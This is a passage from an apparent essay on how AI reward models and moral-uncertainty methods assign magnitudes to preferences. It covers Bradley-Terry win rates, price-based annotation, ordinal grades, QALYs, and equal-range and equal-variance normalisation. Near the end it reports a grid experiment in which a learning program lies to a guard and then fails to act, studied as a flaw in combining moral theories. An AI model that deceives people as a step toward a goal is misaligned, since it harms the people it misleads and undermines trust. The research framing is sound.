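Win rates of 73% and 88% again give differences of about 1 and 2, and a win rate of 99% gives about 4.6. Researchers also use such models to fit utilities to language models' choices.

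The best argument for taking these numbers seriously is that they yield testable predictions. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, each difference is about 1 on the scale, so A and C differ by about 2. People should then choose A over C about 88% of the time. If such predictions hold across many options, one number per option is enough to summarise all the choices. Skalse and colleagues make this argument precise by showing that, given unlimited data, noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than error-free ones.

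They also warn that many other kinds of noise don't have this property. Even the choice between Thurstone's curve and the Bradley-Terry curve matters when one option nearly always wins. On the Bradley-Terry curve, a 99.99% win rate implies a difference between the options about nine times as large as a 73% win rate does, but on Thurstone's only about six times as large. Comparisons between a severe harm and a trivial one are likely to fall in this range, and finding out which curve fits better would take tens of thousands of repetitions of the same comparison.

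### Frequency and importance

A more basic objection is that win rates may measure how easily people can tell two options apart. Nearly everyone would pick $11 over $10 and $1,000 over $10, even though the second difference is far larger.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example from language model training. In one pair of answers, the only difference is an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

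The error can also go the other way. Suppose the medical mistake is so subtle that graders spot it only occasionally and choose the correct answer 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then about 0.2. If graders choose the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time, the difference for spelling is 4.6, so the reward model gives correct spelling 23 times as much weight as avoiding a dangerous error.

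Someone who thinks choices reveal the scale could reply that graders should instead compare a medically correct answer that has a spelling mistake with a perfectly spelled one that gives dangerous advice. The correct answer's win rate would again be close to 100%, which would show that the medical error matters more, but not how much more. To measure that, one could add spelling mistakes to the correct answer until graders had no preference between the two. This is the unit-object method with spelling mistakes as the unit, and it has the same problem with additivity, since the hundredth mistake may make an answer unreadable.

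Whitfill and Slocum also asked people to put a price on improvements to answers. The prices clustered more tightly than the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model, with fewer extreme values. They see this as evidence against the model, but it is weaker evidence than the spelling example. The curve describes noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, whereas the prices came from many different pairs.

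### Consistency and disagreement

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in reward by β, a parameter for how reliable a grader is. The choices depend only on the product of the two. Doubling a grader's noise is the same as halving β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which this lowers the grader's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Someone who fitted the standard model to these choices would conclude that the difference in reward had dropped from 2.2 to 1.1, although the grader's values had not changed.

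Whole datasets have the same ambiguity. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the share of correct labels depends on both the graders' ability and the spread of rewards among the answers. The paper calculates one case in which about 67.5% of labels are correct. Either careful graders comparing similar answers or careless graders comparing very different ones could produce this figure.

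If β were the same for every comparison, it would only change the unit of the scale. But Liu and colleagues note that the same person may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others. Suppose graders have a β of 2 for spelling and 0.5 for medicine. A spelling improvement with a true value of 1 gets a learned difference of 2, while a medical improvement with a true value of 3 gets 1.5. The reward model then wrongly ranks the spelling improvement above the medical one, and collecting more data of the same kind would make its estimates more precise without correcting the order.

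Estimating β separately for each grader is possible if the graders share the same values and label the same pairs. Estimating β for each topic is much harder. If graders only compare spelling with spelling and medicine with medicine, a high β for spelling has exactly the same effect on their choices as a larger unit for spelling.

Win rates can also reflect disagreement between people. The standard model assumes that all graders share one set of rewards. If 73 out of 100 graders always prefer blunt honesty and the other 27 always prefer a gentle evasion, the model infers a reward difference of 1. It would infer the same difference if all 100 graders were nearly indifferent and each chose honesty 73% of the time, even though everyone in the first group may feel strongly.

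### Learning from one comparison per pair

So far we have assumed that developers know the win rates. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison between any two answers, which is too few to calculate a win rate.

If each answer appears in only one comparison, every winner has also won all its comparisons. Unless developers penalise large rewards or stop training early, the learned differences in reward then grow without limit, as they do for the lies and injuries that graders always rank the same way.

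A few repetitions would not be enough to measure large differences in reward. An option that wins 99% of the time has a 37% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row, and one that wins 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. Those win rates correspond to reward differences of 4.6 and 6.9.

The appendix of *ResponseRank* replies that reward models learn from many pairs together. A neural network tends to give similar answers similar rewards, so it pools evidence across similar pairs. For example, 100 conversations with different frightened patients might each have a truthful answer and an evasive one. Graders see each pair once, so no single pair provides a frequency, but they prefer the truthful answer in 73 of the 100. A network that treats these pairs as alike will fit the data best if it gives the truthful answers a reward about 1 higher. A much larger difference would make the 27 other choices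 too improbable.

There is some evidence that this works. The appendix reports tests on artificial data with known utilities, where a standard Bradley-Terry model learned differences whose sizes reliably correlated with the true ones. One dataset had no noise in its choices, so win rates for individual pairs could not have revealed the sizes in that dataset. They must have come from the way the network generalises, which happened to suit the artificial utilities but might not suit moral values.

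The appendix also argues that it would be hard to train good models on human feedback if the learned differences were arbitrary. This argument is less convincing, because a correct ranking is enough whenever a model can improve one answer without making another worse.

Pooling solves the problem of having only one comparison per pair, but how often graders reject a flaw still differs from how much the flaw matters. A network that pools thousands of comparisons involving spelling mistakes will learn more accurately that graders almost always reject them, and will still give them a large difference in reward. *ResponseRank* describes the preference strength that models recover this way as potentially weak and noisy, and proposes adding signals such as how long people take to choose.

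Pooling also requires similar pairs. *ResponseRank* notes that if graders compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for comparing rewards across the two. Developers could in principle collect the missing comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and proves under certain assumptions that comparing answers to different prompts makes labels more accurate, because the differences in reward tend to be larger. Such comparisons would link the two scales, but the conversion between them would still be in units of the graders' noise, and graders may well be noisier when comparing a poem with code than when comparing two poems.

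## The view that people must be asked how much

Developers who infer magnitudes from the noise in people's choices must assume that graders are equally noisy about poems, code and medicine. Some researchers would rather ask people how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers have no real alternative to asking, because rankings lack the information a system needs.

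### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only rankings of answers can always select the model a developer would prefer. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second to a cookery question. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers the first model, while one who cares more about cookery prefers the second. Both developers agree about which answer to each question is better, so they would supply identical rankings, however many we asked for. The method would therefore have to pick the same model for both developers, and that model would be the wrong one for one of them.

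The proof assumes error-free rankings. Someone who thinks choices reveal the scale could reply that the two developers would make different mistakes, which would distinguish them. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Whitfill and Slocum rely on separate arguments to do so, such as one about a spelling mistake that graders reject as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much worse the wrong model might be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as having a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and training as learning when to use each one. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

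For example, suppose a model can't distinguish easy maths problems from hard ones, and must either always answer directly or always double-check. On each of two easy problems, a direct answer is worth 1 and a double-checked one 0.9, because it takes longer to read. On a hard problem, the direct answer is worth 0 and the double-checked one 1. The direct answer ranks higher on two of the three problems, but double-checking is worth 2.8 in total and answering directly only 2.

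Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They prove that for any method based on rankings, distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Because distortion is a worst case, with utilities chosen to make rankings as misleading as possible, ordinary training may lose much less.

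They also consider noisy choices. In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)). Doubling both utilities leaves this probability unchanged, so the choices contain no information about how much is at stake in each question. Distortion then grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. The more familiar version, which uses exponentials, avoids this problem, but developers would have to know that it was the right model.

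Rankings may already be discouraging useful habits, such as checking work. Zhao and colleagues took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, only one of which showed the model going back to check its work. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human grader, ranked the answer without the checking higher in a substantial majority of cases.

Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that adding a small number of judgements of magnitude to rankings keeps distortion below a fixed limit. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples it. The judgements must measure utility well, though, and Zhao and colleagues say that how to collect them in practice is an open question.

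### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum's answer is to ask for prices. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt, picks the better one, and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. If the price is w, training adjusts the rewards to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − w)²

The difference in reward between two answers then estimates how much more the better one is worth in dollars. An improvement worth $5 on one prompt counts as much as five improvements worth $1 on others, so the relative weight of improvements on different prompts depends on the amounts annotators state rather than how consistently they choose. This is the unit-object method with a dollar as the unit instead of the box.

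Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this method always selects the preferred model. They assume that preferences between models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and that every extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants. The annotators said that naming a price made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. The prices look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. In one, a full answer to a question about common data structures was compared with the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the annotator's price was 6.34. In the other, both answers explained "nuclear family" reasonably, and the price was 0.13.

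Some annotators valued each improvement in money, while others compared it with a reference improvement that counted as 1. The final dataset mixes both kinds of judgement.

### Do prices produce better models?

In the simplest test, a model trained on prices predicted new ones with 55.92% less error than a model trained only on which answer won. This shows that the prices aren't pure noise, but the comparison is a little unfair, since only the first model was trained to predict prices.

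In a more direct test, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators which of two models they preferred overall. Deciding between two chatbots could normally take weeks, so the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators ranked and priced the answers to each prompt, and then chose between the models. The researchers used either the rankings or the prices to set how much weight to put on each model, and checked whether the preferred model got more than half the weight. Prices gave the right result in 90.27% of 401 cases, and rankings in 83.29%.

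The whole difference comes from 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed. Prices were right in 44 of these and rankings in 16 (both could count as right when the annotator was indifferent). The gap is large, but there are two reasons for caution. Annotators who have just priced three improvements might add up those prices when they choose between the models. The researchers also piloted several designs before expanding the one with promising results, which makes a favourable outcome more likely.

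Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on simulated judgements. They used a reward model to score pairs of answers and treated its scores as the truth. One version of the language model learned from the sign of each difference in score and the other from its exact size. The second version reached a 50% higher average score, and was better after 2,000 training steps than the first was after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on the pairs with the largest differences. So magnitudes are very useful if they are perfectly accurate, but a simulation can't test whether people's judgements are that accurate.

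The results with real prices are much less impressive:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the annotator's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting each pair by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighting each pair by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agrees when the better answer is better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
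| Agrees when the better answer is better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models agree with annotators barely more often than chance. The model trained on prices does a little better on important pairs and considerably worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum see this as the method working as intended, by putting less effort into stylistic improvements. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the method's value depend on whether style matters as little as the prices imply.

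The size of the benefit also varies with β, the weight of the penalty on moving away from the reference model. The table uses a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.01, the model trained on prices agreed with annotators 65% of the time and the other model 50%. With a β of 0.25, both agreed only 34% of the time. The model trained on prices never did worse on this measure, but the results are reported without margins of error.

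### Is a dollar the same for everyone?

A rich annotator might pay $20 for an improvement, while a poor annotator who cares about it just as much would pay $2. If we train on the raw prices, the rich annotator's opinions count ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this by dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. They justify the division with their theorem about which changes to rewards are harmless.

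But the theorem requires the same multiplier for every prompt. Only one annotator priced each pair in the training data, so dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation can put different prompts in different units. For example, two annotators might have identical wealth and values, but one gets mostly medical questions and the other mostly spelling mistakes. If the first annotator's prices have a standard deviation of $10 and the second's have a standard deviation of $1, a $10 medical improvement counts the same as a $1 spelling improvement after the division. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would largely prevent this.

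Random assignment would not help with annotators who really care by different amounts. Someone who thinks most differences between chatbot answers are trivial might give prices between 10 and 30 cents. The division stretches these prices until they count as much as those of someone who thinks a great deal is at stake. The division is a form of variance normalisation, so it is itself a choice of scale.

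Whitfill and Slocum say they want to learn the preferences of one person or organisation, the developer, rather than combine the preferences of many people. On that view, differences in wealth between annotators are a source of measurement error, but they become a question of fairness if the system is supposed to serve the public.

No one paid the prices they stated, and people tend to state higher prices than they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experiments often find no major difference between stated and real payments. If everyone exaggerated every price by the same factor, only the unit would change, but exaggerating more on some topics than on others would distort the learned values. For example, if people triple their prices when an answer concerns someone's safety but state accurate prices for spelling, the learned exchange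 rate between safety and spelling is wrong by a factor of three.

The annotators also had some reason to guess what others would say, because they earned bonuses for agreeing with each other. Even so, they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

### Grades instead of prices

Many datasets contain a cruder kind of magnitude, with annotators rating one answer "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that training only on wins and losses discards this information.

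To use the grades, developers have to decide how large each one is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how earlier methods did this by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for instance, tried an extra reward margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Nothing about the words implies that "significantly better" is three times "slightly better" rather than ten times.

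Afsharrad and colleagues learn the sizes from data. In their model, the annotator perceives the difference in reward with some noise, and the grade depends on which interval the perceived difference falls in. If the boundaries turn out to be 0.5, 1 and 4, for example, the highest grade covers only perceived differences above 4. Training fits the boundaries and the rewards together.

This solves the problem of unequal steps, but the unit still comes from the assumed noise. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some set of rewards and boundaries fits every grade, multiplying them all by a number greater than 1 improves the fit. The rewards and boundaries then grow without limit, just as rewards do when graders always prefer the same option. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large boundaries, so the strength of the penalty helps set the scale.

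In one comparison on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, the method made 282 errors and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433. The average size of an error also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues consider the more dramatic improvement. The drop in size is hard to interpret, though, because the penalty shrinks the rewards, which can make errors smaller without making them less serious or changing their number.

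On new examples, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted training grades by one level to imitate badly calibrated annotators, and performance hardly changed even when every grade was shifted. The boundaries between grades can move to compensate when everyone is too generous, but not as easily when "significantly better" means one thing for poems and another for medical advice. An annotator who has read fifty poems may well use the top grade for the best of them, although much less is at stake than in a question about drug doses.

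### Signs of strength that nobody states

People may reveal how strongly they prefer something without being asked. They tend to choose faster when the preference is strong, and annotators are more likely to agree about a large difference than a small one. But raw response times are hard to compare, because some people read more slowly and some answers are longer.

*ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of such signals, and only within groups where they should be comparable. For example, it sorts one annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger differences in reward to the faster ones.

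An order among differences is much more informative than an order among options. Suppose we know that a bruise is worse than a lie, and a lie is worse than nothing. If we also learn that the step from a lie to a bruise is larger than the step from nothing to a lie, the bruise must be more than twice as bad as the lie. Under reasonable assumptions, enough comparisons of this kind determine all the values up to an affine transformation.

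With simulated annotators who worked at different speeds, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. In simulated control tasks, where the signal was the true difference in performance, it generally led to better behaviour, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

The real test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements of each pair. The researchers tried three signals of strength and measured the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the same kind of test:

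- **Agreement among the four annotators** raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the standard model, and matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- **Stated strength**, where annotators had called a preference "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- **Response time** did poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

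These results are some evidence against the view that we must ask people how much, because self-reports, the signal closest to what that view recommends, hardly helped. *ResponseRank* suggests that self-reports are noisy and that a label with only two levels leaves few comparisons to put in order. A question with more levels might have done better.

The signal that worked was agreement, which is close to a win rate, so it can overstate the importance of an obvious spelling mistake just as the Bradley-Terry model does. The benchmark wouldn't detect this because it tests whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not whether the differences between their scores are the right size.

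### Trading years of life for health

Health economists have been asking people for magnitudes for decades, and governments act on the answers. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year in perfect health. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, explains how it uses QALYs in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula turns each set of answers into a number, where 0 is being dead and 1 is perfect health. Two years at 0.5 are worth one QALY.

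A simple rating would not justify this multiplication. The same questionnaire includes a scale from 0 to 100, which *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* describes as running from the worst health you can imagine to the best. Someone who rates their health at 50 hasn't said they would give up half their remaining life to be well. People may also imagine very different worst cases.

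Economists therefore ask people to make trades. In a time trade-off, a person might compare ten years with severe back pain to a shorter life in perfect health. If they find eight healthy years just as good, life with the pain has a value of 0.8. A standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The person compares living with the pain to an operation that either cures it or kills them. If they are indifferent when the chance of a cure is 90%, the value is 0.9.

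The two methods can give different values for the same person. Someone who dreads any risk of death will accept the operation only if it is very safe, which raises the value from the gamble. Someone who cares little about the distant future will easily give up the last few years of life, which lowers the value from the time trade-off. A system that learned from one method would then weigh pain against death differently from one that learned from the other.

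*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports the latest British time trade-off study. Researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states and left out any values that participants said they would reconsider. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire can describe 3,125 states, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

NICE's previous scale came from a 1993 survey and a version of the questionnaire with three possible answers per question instead of five. Both scales put death at 0 and perfect health at 1, and the worst state has a similar value on each, −0.594 on the old scale and −0.567 on the new one (negative values are for states people consider worse than death). But the values in between changed a lot, and Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that the average across all states rose from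 0.137 to 0.322.

Suppose a change of scale moves serious illness from 0.4 to 0.6 and mild illness from 0.8 to 0.85. A drug that gives seriously ill people one more year of life used to provide 0.4 QALYs and now provides 0.6. A drug that turns serious illness into mild illness for a year also used to provide 0.4 but now provides only 0.25, even though neither drug's effects on patients have changed.

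Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. The estimated health gains from cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, rose by 12.5% on average. For non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it, including those for migraine, eczema and psoriasis, the gains fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body.

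NICE argues that the new values are more accurate, because the old ones reflect the attitudes of the early 1990s and researchers now have better methods. That may be right, but Biz and colleagues attribute the changes to several things, including different participants, ways of asking and statistical models. Some pairs of health states even swapped order. We have no independent measure of how bad a state of health is, so we can't easily tell how much of the change corrects the old values and how much comes from the method.

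Still, unlike most reward models, the health service has written exchange rates between longer life and better life and between health and money, and people who would lose from a change can see them and object. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, which *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the health economics group OHE, describes as the first increase in 20 years.

### Can money price moral harms?

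Whitfill and Slocum's dataset consists mostly of ordinary chat, where a price is a natural measure because the person paying also benefits. For example, someone who would pay for a better explanation of data structures would use it themselves. But when a care robot lies to a patient, the annotator loses nothing, so their price measures how much they would give up for a stranger. That depends on their generosity as well as on how bad the lie is.

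Money also works best as a measure of value when the amounts are small. An annotator who would pay $1 for one improvement and $5 for another probably values the second about five times as much, because neither sum affects their life much. The assumption that every dollar is worth the same becomes implausible at the prices people might put on a permanent injury. Nobody can pay more than they have, so the worst harms would all be priced close to the annotator's total wealth and would be almost equally bad on the learned scale.

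One could instead ask people how much money they would accept to let the harm happen. Their wealth would no longer limit their answers, but many would refuse any sum. The training formula requires a number, so developers would have to drop these refusals or invent a price for them. Dropping them would exclude the people who object most strongly and make the harm look less serious.

A different unit might help. For the care robot, we could ask patients what chance of a bruise, or how many extra days in hospital, they would accept to avoid being lied to. These questions express the trade-off in things that happen to the person answering, as a time trade-off does. This approach still requires that the harms add up, and the amounts people give often change surprisingly little with the number of victims or incidents.

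Annotators may also have no price in mind until someone asks. In *Position*, a paper on why human feedback may not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often construct an answer on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most for AI alignment. Annotators can enter a number whether or not they already had one in mind, so a complete dataset of prices is no evidence against this.

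Even an accurate scale for each person doesn't show how to weigh one person's benefit against another's. NICE, for example, multiplies the QALYs gained from treating a condition by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough.

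## The view that a rule can set the scale

Sometimes people can't say how many lies are as bad as an injury, or their answers differ too much to be useful. Some philosophers and engineers would then set the exchange rate with a fixed rule, for example by stretching or shrinking the scales until they all have the same range or variance.

### How large numbers take over

Moral philosophers ran into this problem when they asked what people should do if they are unsure which moral theory is right. Someone might have a high credence (degree of belief) in utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. They might also have some credence in a deontological theory, on which certain rules hold even when breaking them would do more good. The obvious approach is to score each action under each theory, multiply the scores by the credences, and add:

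value of action a = C₁·W₁(a) + C₂·W₂(a) + …

Here C₁ is the credence in the first theory and W₁(a) is the action's "choiceworthiness", the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right.

This sum favours whichever theory uses larger numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone switches it to a track where it will hit one. Suppose five people are on the main track. Utilitarianism assigns −1 for each person hit, and deontology assigns −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. The sum then favours switching if the credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Changing deontology's score for switching to −10 leaves the theory the same but raises the threshold to 71%.

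A theory with very little credence can also determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The first contains a collapsed person, and the second has a 50% chance of containing four people. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 99%, going to the first room scores −2 and going to the second scores −1. Under deontology, which has a credence of 1%, the first room scores −1,000 and the second −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are about −12 for the first room and −101 for the second, so the robot goes to the first room even though the theory with 99% of the credence favors the second.

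Matching the theories' units at a case where they agree doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which case we choose. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, using two forms of utilitarianism that maximise total and average wellbeing. If we match their units in a world with one person, the total view outweighs the average view in almost every real decision about population size, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If we match them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view outweighs the total view almost every time.

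### Equal range and equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same best and worst scores:

equal range: W′(a) = (W(a) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to give every theory the same variance. Writing μ for a theory's average score and σ for its standard deviation,

equal variance: W′(a) = (W(a) − μ) / σ

Both rules remove the arbitrary unit. In the trolley problem, scoring the broken moral rule at −1 or −10 makes no difference, and with only two options, the theory with more credence determines the choice.

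The rules differ when there are more options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who could save her family from a murderer by telling a lie. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options at one of two levels, "forbidden" and "permitted", so equal range makes a lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie should then let her family die, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

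Equal variance makes this problem smaller. In a set of 100 options, the absolutist theory might score half at 0 and half at −1, while the other theory scores one at 100, one at −100, and the rest close to 0. A forbidden act then counts for 200 of the other theory's points under equal range, but only about 28 under equal variance. With 1% credence in absolutism, the penalty is 2 points under equal range and 0.28 under equal variance, so a lie that does 1 point of good is wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

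Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for equal variance, both based on the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence.

One argument starts from uniform theories, which score all options the same and so have no influence on any decision. It measures another theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. If there are two options, each theory is a point on a graph, and the uniform theories form a diagonal line. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the line as a theory with scores of 3 and 4. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving every theory the same distance also gives them the same variance. That conclusion depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we measure it by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equal range.

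The other argument borrows from the study of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided among theories, and we slightly increase the credence in one of them. Equal variance is the only rule under which the expected decision improves by the same amount whichever theory we choose, judged by that theory's own normalised scores. If we count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, not how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalises the average difference between two options.

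Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equal variance only tentatively. I think they are right to be tentative, because each argument depends on a further choice about what "influence" means, and other reasonable choices lead to other rules.

### Which options to count

A variance is always taken over some set of options. The simplest approach is to use the options in the decision at hand, but then every decision has equally high stakes for every theory. Choosing whether to tell a small lie would matter as much to a utilitarian as choosing whether to let a million people die.

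Setting the scale by a rule can lead to decisions that are bad by every theory's standards. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods that avoid comparing theories have this problem, including variance normalisation. Suppose a robot gives equal credence to three theories and has to make three yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" is 3 points worse than "no" on one theory and 1 point better on the other two, and a different theory loses each time. Normalising within each decision makes all these gaps equal, so two theories outweigh one and the robot chooses "yes" three times. The result scores −1 on every theory, whereas three "no"s would have scored 0.

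Normalising over all three decisions together would avoid this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour normalising more broadly, over every set of options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each set seemed before the person had any evidence. They accept that this is hard to use, but say they are describing which decision is correct, not how to find it. The difficulty is still a problem for a robot, because it has to find the correct decision.

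The set of options also has to be divided up somehow. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares five rules and finds none that is clearly best. One of Armstrong's worries about equal variance is that it changes when someone adds a copy of an existing option. The care robot shows why this matters:

| | Truth | Evasive answer | Lie |
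|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Safety | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With equal weights, truth and lying tie. If the robot can word one of them in two ways and we count the wordings as separate options, the other wins. Equal range is unaffected by such duplicates, and Armstrong finds that this seemingly crude method has the best formal properties of the five, but it doesn't help Sophie.

A reader commenting on the post suggests giving $1 the same value in every theory, which would connect this approach to pricing. The reader also notes that a theory in which money has little value would then get enormous weight, because we would have to scale up all its numbers to make a dollar worth as much as it is in the other theories.

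### Combining one person's preferences

Armstrong has also proposed a way to combine one person's conflicting preferences. It starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The method would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb the person's thinking as little as possible.

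The method next groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A nurse's dislike of lying to one frightened patient might become a general preference for honesty. The method then normalises these general preferences, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Preferences about one's own preferences can change the weights. If the nurse wishes she cared less about being liked, her preference for being liked gets a lower weight.

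Armstrong leaves open whether the normalisation should follow a general rule or the trade-offs the person already makes, but thinks a person's own exchange rates should ultimately decide. The proposal therefore needs the same magnitudes other researchers try to get from choices or prices, and a rule would only fill the gaps. Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people have little experience of them. This seems reasonable, but severe injuries are extreme too, and a mistake in weighting them could do a lot of damage.

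Armstrong describes the result as a construction, because people's preferences are too incomplete and contradictory to have one correct answer. There would be many ways to carry out the steps, and Armstrong hopes that all of them would avoid disasters, partly because the sum would include a strong preference against killing everyone.

### Trolley problems in a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman ran an early test of such rules in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. They built trolley problems on small grids in which the program moves one square at a time. They wrote the scores for utilitarianism and deontology by hand and compared two ways of combining them.

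In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which gets a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to spend its votes to get the best result by its own theory. Because every theory has the same budget, the units of a theory's scores don't matter.

With only one decision to make, both networks cast all their votes for their preferred action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When a single budget of votes had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the networks learned to save some votes if few people were at risk in the first.

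Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the problem, the program could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and there were two people on the side track. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is nearly the best option on both theories. But apart from small errors in training, the agent using Nash voting always pushed the man or did nothing, because the vote went to the option that ranked highest on the theory with more credence.

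Variance voting, which uses the equal-variance rule, did well on both tests. It switched more readily when more people were on the main track, even with a single decision, and it chose the compromise when the credences were similar. In the table above, the two theories happen to have the same variance, so normalising over the three options favours switching whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

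A further experiment showed that a good rule for combining scores isn't enough. To reach the large man, the program first had to lie to a guard. A standard learning method calculated the utilitarian scores as if the program would go on to push the man after lying. In many cases the program therefore lied but then didn't push anyone, because deontology prevailed at that point. This was worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed the problem by basing each theory's scores on a prediction of what the program would actually do next.

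These environments are tiny, with two theories and one training run for each variant. They show what the rules do, but not whether the rules would give sensible results with realistic moral theories.

### The doomsday option

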